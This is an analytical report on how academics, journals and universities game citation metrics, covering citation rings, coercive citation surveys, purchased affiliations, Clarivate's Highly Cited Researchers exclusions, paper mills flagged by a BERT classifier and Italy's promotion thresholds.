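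One of the editors blamed CAPES, an agency of Brazil's education ministry that judges graduate programmes partly by the impact factors of the journals in which their students publish. Few students therefore wanted to publish in new Brazilian journals, which kept those journals in the trap Biagioli describes for new journals in general. An editor of another journal in the ring, the *Jornal Brasileiro de Pneumologia*, said the scheme was also meant to draw attention to Brazilian research, attract better papers and raise quality.

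The editors hoped that a higher impact factor would attract better manuscripts. This hope had some basis, since authors do choose journals by impact factor. But neither editor offered evidence that better manuscripts had arrived, and honest journals competing for the same authors were at a disadvantage.

Reviewers can also demand citations. *Uncovering a "citation ring"* (Fisch, 2026) describes allegations against a computer scientist who has published more than 440 articles in ten years, with over 1,000 co-authors. María de los Ángeles Oviedo García, an economist at the University of Seville, alleges that he and his co-authors passed review assignments to one another and told authors whose work they reviewed to cite the group's papers. He denies any coordination or pressure. She could make her case only because some publishers disclose who edited each article, information that many journals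 keep confidential.

### Buying highly cited researchers

Universities can buy citations without faking any. Barbara Kehm, who studies higher education, describes in chapter 6 how two Saudi universities recruited researchers from a list of the world's most highly cited. *Science* reported the practice in December 2011. The universities offered about $70,000 a year to scientists at institutions like Cambridge and Harvard. In return, the scientists had to visit briefly once a year and name the Saudi university as an affiliation in all their publications. Some refused. In March 2012 *The Australian* named sixty highly cited researchers whom one of the two universities had appointed as "distinguished scientists", including some who had already retired.

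Within two or three years, both universities went from unranked to between 200th and 300th in the Shanghai ranking, which gives credit for highly cited researchers and for publications. Kehm attributes the rise to the recruitment. She doesn't separate its effect from that of other changes at the universities, but their own research is unlikely to have improved enough in so short a time. The citations were real and the researchers were formally appointed, but the universities were getting credit for work done mostly elsewhere.

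The researchers on such lists can therefore be worth a lot of money to a university, so the rules for compiling them matter. Clarivate, which took over the citation databases from Thomson Reuters, now publishes the list as Highly Cited Researchers. The 2026 edition, published on 18 November, names 6,802 people. According to Clarivate's *Highly Cited Researchers* (2026), a researcher's primary affiliation must be their home institution, typically near where they live, where they have a permanent post and do most of their work. In 2024 the company added checks for complicated cases, often by asking the institutions for confirmation. An appointment that requires one short visit a year should not qualify as a primary affiliation, although a researcher may still list it as a secondary one.

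Clarivate also excludes people from its Highly Cited Researchers list if their publication or citation records look suspicious. By its own count, it excluded about 300 in 2021, or 4.5 per cent of candidates, and about 2,000 in 2024, or 23 per cent. In 2025 it excluded 2,400, according to Retraction Watch's *Math is back as Clarivate boosts integrity markers in Highly Cited Researchers*. The grounds include unusual levels of self-citation or of citation within a group, papers retracted over integrity problems, and "hyper-prolific" authorship, meaning an implausibly large number of papers. Hyper-prolific authorship accounted for 432 of the exclusions in 2025. Times Higher Education's *'Hyperprolific authors' omitted from highly cited researcher list* (2025) reported that most of those 432 researchers worked in China.

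The eightfold rise in four years may overstate the growth of manipulation, because Clarivate was also looking harder. It began to use Retraction Watch's database of retracted papers in 2022, and in 2025 it applied its criteria more consistently to all candidates. An exclusion also does not prove misconduct, since some researchers may put their names on every paper from a very large laboratory. Even on a cautious reading, though, the figures cast doubt on citation counts, because in 2024 Clarivate thought that nearly a quarter of the people who qualified on citations did not belong on the list.

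Mathematics was such a problem that Clarivate dropped the category for two years, restoring it in 2025. Mathematicians cite relatively few papers and work in many small specialities, so even a small group of colleagues citing one another can crowd out more influential researchers. Clarivate now screens the most cited mathematics papers before counting them.

Clarivate keeps its exact thresholds secret because publishing them might encourage gaming, which is one side of Griesemer's dilemma. The policy also illustrates the other side, since researchers can't find out how close they came to the threshold and Clarivate says it cannot respond to requests to review individual cases. A scientist who misses out on a promotion because of a wrongful exclusion would have no obvious way to get the exclusion corrected.

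### The cost of a higher number

Whenever a number rose, there was no evidence that the research had improved, but the resources required varied widely. The Antkare experiment took little more than a free program and a web page. The Brazilian editors needed willing authors and space in their reference lists. If all sixty of the "distinguished scientists" received $70,000, that university was spending $4.2 million a year. Methods that need few resources are open to more people, but high cost won't stop an institution that expects to earn more than it spends.

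Manipulation also harms people who took no part in it. When Thomson Reuters suspended a journal, all its authors lost the benefit of an impact factor, including those who had added no unnecessary references. When a university rises in a ranking by paying researchers to list it as an affiliation, other universities fall.

These cases don't show how common gaming is. Labbé, Richardson and Morgenstern revealed their own hoaxes, and people noticed most of the others because the manipulation was crude or the numbers were extreme. A computer can easily find identical reference lists, and an impact factor that more than quadruples in a year is easy to notice. A careful editor who raised a journal's impact factor from 1.1 to 1.4 would need only 30 extra citations per 100 articles and probably wouldn't be questioned.

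## Surveys and statistics on how common gaming is and what causes it

To estimate how often editors, reviewers and authors get away with gaming, researchers have surveyed academics and searched large collections of papers and reviews.

### Surveys of coercive citation

Wilhite and Fong (2012), in *Coercive Citation in Academic Publishing*, surveyed American academics in economics, sociology, psychology and business. They counted a request for more citations to the editor's own journal as coercive if the editor neither named relevant articles nor said that the manuscript failed to credit earlier work. According to The Conversation's *Unethical journals tell academics to pad their papers with citations*, 40 per cent of the 6,672 respondents knew of the practice, and half of those, or one in five of all respondents, had experienced it.

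The survey relied on respondents' memories of the previous five years. In the comments on The Scholarly Kitchen's *When journal editors coerce authors to self cite* (2012), a reader counted about 134 accused journals, 52 of them named by only one respondent. An employee of an association with journals on the list objected that the survey documented a perception without proof. Some respondents may have misread a request or confused two journals with similar titles, but that is much less likely when dozens of people independently name the same journal.

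*Authorship and citation manipulation in academic research* (Fong and Wilhite, 2017) extended the survey to eighteen disciplines, including medicine, engineering and the natural sciences. This time 14.1 per cent of respondents reported coercion. The rate was lower because the new fields had less coercion. It isn't evidence that editors had reformed, since the answers from business and the social sciences still dated from 2010. If the second survey included all the answers from the first, the rate among the other respondents was only about 6 or 7 per cent. The odds of coercion were nearly four times the cross-discipline average in marketing and a fifth of it in mathematics.

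Only about 12,000 of the 110,000 people whom Fong and Wilhite emailed replied, and those with a grievance had more reason to reply. If everyone who had experienced coercion answered, the true rate among the people they emailed would be about 1.5 per cent. The differences between groups are more reliable than the overall rate. Assistant professors' odds of being coerced were more than 40 per cent higher than full professors', and editors were more likely to press authors whose papers had few co-authors. Fong and Wilhite had predicted both patterns, assuming that editors would choose people poorly placed to refuse and would avoid annoying many authors at once. Faulty memory alone would not easily produce these patterns.

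Surveys of coercion also miss authors who add citations before anyone asks them to. In the 2012 survey, over half of respondents said they would add superfluous citations to a paper before submitting it to a journal known for coercion.

### Reviewers who want to be cited

Reviewers, like editors, can press authors to add citations. *Cite-seeing and reviewing* describes a survey of 220 researchers at an American environmental health institute, in which 22.7 per cent said reviewers had asked for unnecessary references to the reviewers' own work. Barnett and Rodgers (2025), in *Are peer reviewers influenced by their work being cited?*, analysed more than 37,000 reviews from four journals that publish every review and every version of an article.

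In 441 of those reviews, the reviewer was not cited in the first version and mentioned their own papers in the review. Of these reviewers, 92 per cent approved the second version when it cited them, compared with 76 per cent when it did not.

This looks like an exchange, but authors who add the references have probably also followed the reviewer's other advice, and some of the references may have been needed. Barnett and Rodgers therefore looked at reviewers who recommended other people's papers, and found that they were more likely than others to reject an article outright. This was not true of reviewers who recommended their own papers. Reviewers who wanted a citation may have preferred to give the authors a chance to add it.

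Only 6 per cent of the published reviews mentioned the reviewer's own work. The rate may be higher at journals that keep reviews confidential, although publication is a weak deterrent if few people read the reviews. Those in a random sample averaged 1.2 views a year.

### Paper mills in cancer research

Paper mills sell fabricated papers or places in author lists, and their customers are unlikely to admit using them in a survey. Adrian Barnett, a statistician at Queensland University of Technology (QUT), and his colleagues instead trained a language model called BERT on retracted paper-mill articles to recognise similar wording in other papers. Its accuracy was 0.91, according to a summary by Institut national du cancer (2026), France's national cancer institute. The model flagged 261,245 of about 2.6 million cancer papers, or 9.87 per cent.

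*Paper-mill fakes are cited twice as often as real papers* (Xu Yue, 2026), a news report in Chinese, describes how the team then used the classifier to study citations. The classifier flagged 4,085 (12.3 per cent) of 33,159 papers published in 20 high-impact journals of molecular cancer research between 2012 and 2023. Every journal except *Nature Cancer* had published flagged papers. These papers received up to twice as many citations as the rest, and they tended to cite other flagged papers. Barnett attributes this to customers getting citations as part of their purchase.

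Adam Day, whose company Clear Skies analyses scholarly data, objected that earlier research had found false positives, genuine papers that the classifier labelled as fake. Barnett answered that some of the 4,085 papers may be genuine, but the sample is too large for this to change the overall trend.

How much false positives matter for the 12.3 per cent depends on the error rate. Suppose that the classifier catches 91 per cent of paper-mill products and wrongly flags a share f of genuine papers. If p is the true share of paper-mill products, then

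flagged share = 0.91p + f(1 − p).

If the classifier wrongly flags 9 per cent of genuine papers, a flagged share of 12.3 per cent means that only about 4 per cent of papers come from paper mills, and most of the flagged papers are genuine. If it wrongly flags 1 per cent, between 12 and 13 per cent of papers come from mills. The lower error rate is more plausible, because QUT (2026) reports that the classifier flagged only around 1 per cent of cancer papers from the early 2000s, so it can't have wrongly flagged many more than 1 per cent of the genuine papers from those years. But the error rate may have risen since then if genuine papers have come to resemble paper-mill products, which is more likely if mills copy them.

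Barnett's answer works better for the citation gap. Genuine papers flagged at random would have ordinary citation counts, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. But a large sample does not help if the errors are systematic. If the classifier tends to flag genuine papers on fashionable topics, those papers will be highly cited for legitimate reasons and will also cite one another.

Some citations to suspect papers come from outside the paper mills. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers linked to a scheme that sold authorship. Patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents frequently cited these papers, presumably because the people citing them thought the research was real.

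The citation gap was widest in the first years after publication, which count towards the impact factor. The team estimated that flagged papers raised the two-year citation rate of the *Journal of Experimental & Clinical Cancer Research* by 10 to 21 per cent a year. Its publisher, BMC, said it was reviewing the findings and declined to comment on whether suspect papers had inflated its impact factors. A journal can gain from paper mills in this way without its editors knowing, but the gain also gives editors less reason to look for their papers.

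### Citation cliques

Spanakis, Alexandrou and Spinellis (2026), in *Citation Cliques in Low Impact Journals*, looked for groups of authors who cite one another unusually often. They ranked the journals in each broad subject by Eigenfactor, a score that gives more weight to citations from influential journals. They then matched 9,431 authors who published mainly in the bottom quarter of journals with authors in the same subject who had a similar recent h-index but published mainly in the top quarter.

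The authors in low-impact journals cited their co-authors 6.7 times as often, and their rate of mutual citation was 4.7 times as high. Spanakis and colleagues also identified 277 authors with extreme patterns, of whom 93.5 per cent published mainly in low-impact journals. In the largest group, which had 23 people, most citations went from members at the edge to a few at the centre.

The multiples are large partly because the rates are tiny, at 0.4 per cent for citations to co-authors against 0.06 per cent. Matching by h-index may also have produced some of the difference. Articles in bottom-quarter journals attract few citations from influential journals, so an author there with the same h-index as someone in the top quarter must get citations elsewhere, and co-authors are an obvious source. The method therefore tends to select authors whose co-authors cite them often.

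Spanakis and colleagues suggest that low-impact journals encourage cliques, but people who trade citations may also seek out journals with lax editors. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. Small specialities can also look like cliques without any trading. The researchers caution that labels such as "sycophant" describe a member's position in a network and do not imply intent.

### Fanelli's challenge to the pressure to publish

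In chapter 8 of *Gaming the Metrics*, Daniele Fanelli, who studies research integrity with statistics, argues that there is only weak evidence for the usual explanation of research misconduct, the pressure to publish. Surveys that link pressure to misconduct record what researchers believe. Retractions have risen, but mainly because more journals now retract papers, and the number per retracting journal has been stable for decades. The share of high-impact medical journals with a retraction policy rose from 21 per cent in 2004 to 65 per cent in 2014.

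Fanelli, Rodrigo Costas and Vincent Larivière compared 611 papers retracted and 2,226 papers corrected in 2010 and 2011 with 5,466 other papers from the same journals and issues. Retractions usually result from misconduct, whereas authors usually ask for corrections themselves. If pressure led to misconduct, it should have made retractions more likely, but not corrections. Prolific authors and those who published in high-ranking journals were no more likely than others to have a paper retracted, and at least as likely to have one corrected. Two later studies, one of exaggerated results and the other of duplicated images, reached similar conclusions about prolific authors.

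Fanelli and Larivière also tested the assumption that scientists publish more than they used to. They followed 41,000 authors through the first fifteen years of their careers, using papers from 1900 to 2013. The number of papers per author had risen in most disciplines, but so had the number of co-authors. When they divided each author's papers by the average number of co-authors, the rate was flat or falling in most disciplines. They also found no increase when they counted only first-author papers.

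These results are good evidence against the view that the people who publish most are the most likely to cheat. They are weaker evidence about the effect of pressure, because a professor with a long list of papers may feel less of it than a postdoc with two. All 41,000 authors worked in North America, Europe, Australia or New Zealand, so the second study also leaves out China, where the retraction study found one of the highest risks.

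The results have even less bearing on what Biagioli and Lippman call post-production manipulation. Retractions are mostly for falsified content, and a coerced citation in a sound paper normally stays, so a scientist with no retractions could still have an h-index that would be half as high without citations from friends.

Fanelli suspects that scientists game metrics in a less obvious way, by joining many projects and doing a little work on each, because the h-index gives every co-author full credit for a paper. He calls this "salami-slicing" collaborations, after the practice of splitting one study into several papers. Fong and Wilhite's survey lends this some support, since 35.5 per cent of respondents had added an author who contributed little. Fanelli also suggests that authors hide negative results inside longer papers whose titles and abstracts mention only the positive ones.

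### Cash for papers

Fanelli's comparison of countries is harder to reconcile with his conclusions. The risk of retraction was highest in countries such as China and Turkey, where scientists earn cash for papers in high-impact journals. It was intermediate in the United States, where publications count towards tenure, and lowest in countries such as Britain and the Netherlands, where university funding follows national assessments. Researchers in that last group report the most pressure, so Fanelli concludes that pressure is not to blame and attributes misconduct to "the corruption and greed of individual scientists".

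But if incentives cause misconduct, we would expect it to vary with how countries reward papers. Greed alone could explain the pattern only if scientists were greedier in the countries that pay bonuses. The comparison is weak evidence for either view, because countries differ in many other ways, including how thoroughly they investigate suspect papers. Fanelli warns elsewhere in the chapter that correlations between countries may not hold for individuals, and his own inference about greed has the same problem.

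A better test is to see what happens when the bonuses stop. In February 2020, China's education and science ministries told universities to stop paying cash bonuses for individual papers. Some universities had paid over $30,000 for a single article.

The evidence on what followed is thin. Barnett's classifier flagged 36 per cent of cancer papers from Chinese institutions across the whole period from 1999 to 2024. Across all countries, the flagged share peaked at over 16 per cent in 2022, according to QUT. That was two years after the ban, which would fit a policy that worked slowly because papers take time to write and publish, but the figure isn't specific to China and the later fall may only mean that the mills changed their wording. Chinese researchers also still had an incentive to publish in bulk after the bonuses ended, since papers could help them win posts and grants. Most of the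 hyper-prolific authors whom Clarivate excluded in 2025 worked in China.

### Italy's promotion rule

Evidence on cause is stronger in Italy, because its rules changed at a known time and researchers can compare it with other countries. Under a 2010 reform, anyone who wants to become an associate or full professor must first obtain a national qualification. In the sciences, candidates had to exceed a threshold on two of three indicators: articles, citations and the h-index. The first thresholds were the medians for professors already at that rank, and self-citations counted toward meeting them.

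*Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation* (Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich, 2019) measures each country's "inwardness", the percentage of citations to its papers that come from papers with at least one author in the same country. Inwardness rises when authors cite themselves more or when colleagues in the same country trade citations. The study compares the G10 countries, of which there are eleven. The table shows the increase in inwardness, in percentage points, for five of them and the average for all eleven.

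| Country | 2000–2008 | 2008–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1.82 | 8.29 |
| Germany | 1.69 | 5.47 |
| United Kingdom | 1.45 | 4.40 |
| United States | 0.14 | 2.87 |
| France | 1.57 | 2.68 |
| Average of all eleven | 1.24 | 3.98 |

Before the reform, Italy's inwardness rose at about the same rate as that of similar countries. Afterwards, Italy had the largest increase in 23 of 27 research fields. International collaboration can also raise inwardness, because a paper by French and Italian authors counts as domestic for both countries. But collaboration in Italy was low and did not grow unusually fast. Baccini and colleagues can't rule out that Italians moved to narrower topics with fewer specialists to cite, though it would be odd for this to happen in so many fields at once, and only in Italy.

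The increase sped up around 2010, slightly before the new rules applied. Baccini and colleagues point out that inwardness for 2010 is based on all citations to papers published that year, including later ones, so an author who began to cite a 2010 paper strategically in 2012 would raise the 2010 figure. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the data can't date the change precisely. In 2011 Italy also began using citations to assess its universities, so the study can't separate the effect of that assessment from that of the promotion rule.

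In *The false myth of the surge in Italian self-citations*, D'Antuono and Ciavarella (2019) disputed the result with data on about 100,000 of the world's most cited scientists. The 2,303 Italians among them mostly cited themselves about as much as their French, German and Japanese counterparts. Ranking scientists by their citations in 2017 rather than over their whole careers put 11.5 per cent more Italians on the list, an increase D'Antuono and Ciavarella credited to the evaluations.

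This is a weak rebuttal, because the most cited scientists have the least trouble meeting a threshold set at the median. Even in this group, 2.08 per cent of the Italians cited themselves more than everyone else cited them, compared with 0.56 per cent or less in each of the other five countries. More Italians on the list could mean better research or more citation of Italians by one another.

In *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior*, Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli (2021) tracked over 15,000 Italian professors. They counted a self-citation only when a professor cited their own paper, and controlled for the number of papers available to cite, co-authors and specialisation. Self-citation rates rose by an average of 9.5 per cent after Italy introduced citation-based evaluation. The increase occurred in every discipline and rank, varied with how much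 a professor stood to gain, and did not depend on a few extreme cases.

That link with personal gain is the best evidence that the rule changed behaviour. It does not prove that the extra citations were unjustified, because professors may have become more careful to credit their own relevant work, as Abramo and colleagues note. Self-citation also seems too small to account for all of Italy's increase. Even if every domestic citation in 2008 had been a self-citation, a 9.5 per cent rise would have added only about two points to inwardness, while Italy exceeded the average of the other ten countries by nearly five. The comparison is rough because the two studies measure different things, but citation trading among colleagues could explain some of the remainder.

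Baccini and colleagues see the Italian case as a warning about the Leiden Manifesto's advice to use several indicators, since Italy used three, followed by a committee review. But two of the three depended on citations, and candidates had to meet the thresholds for only two. D'Antuono and Ciavarella, who defend the evaluations, recommend excluding self-citations in future. That would remove the easiest way to reach the thresholds, but it would not stop colleagues from trading citations.
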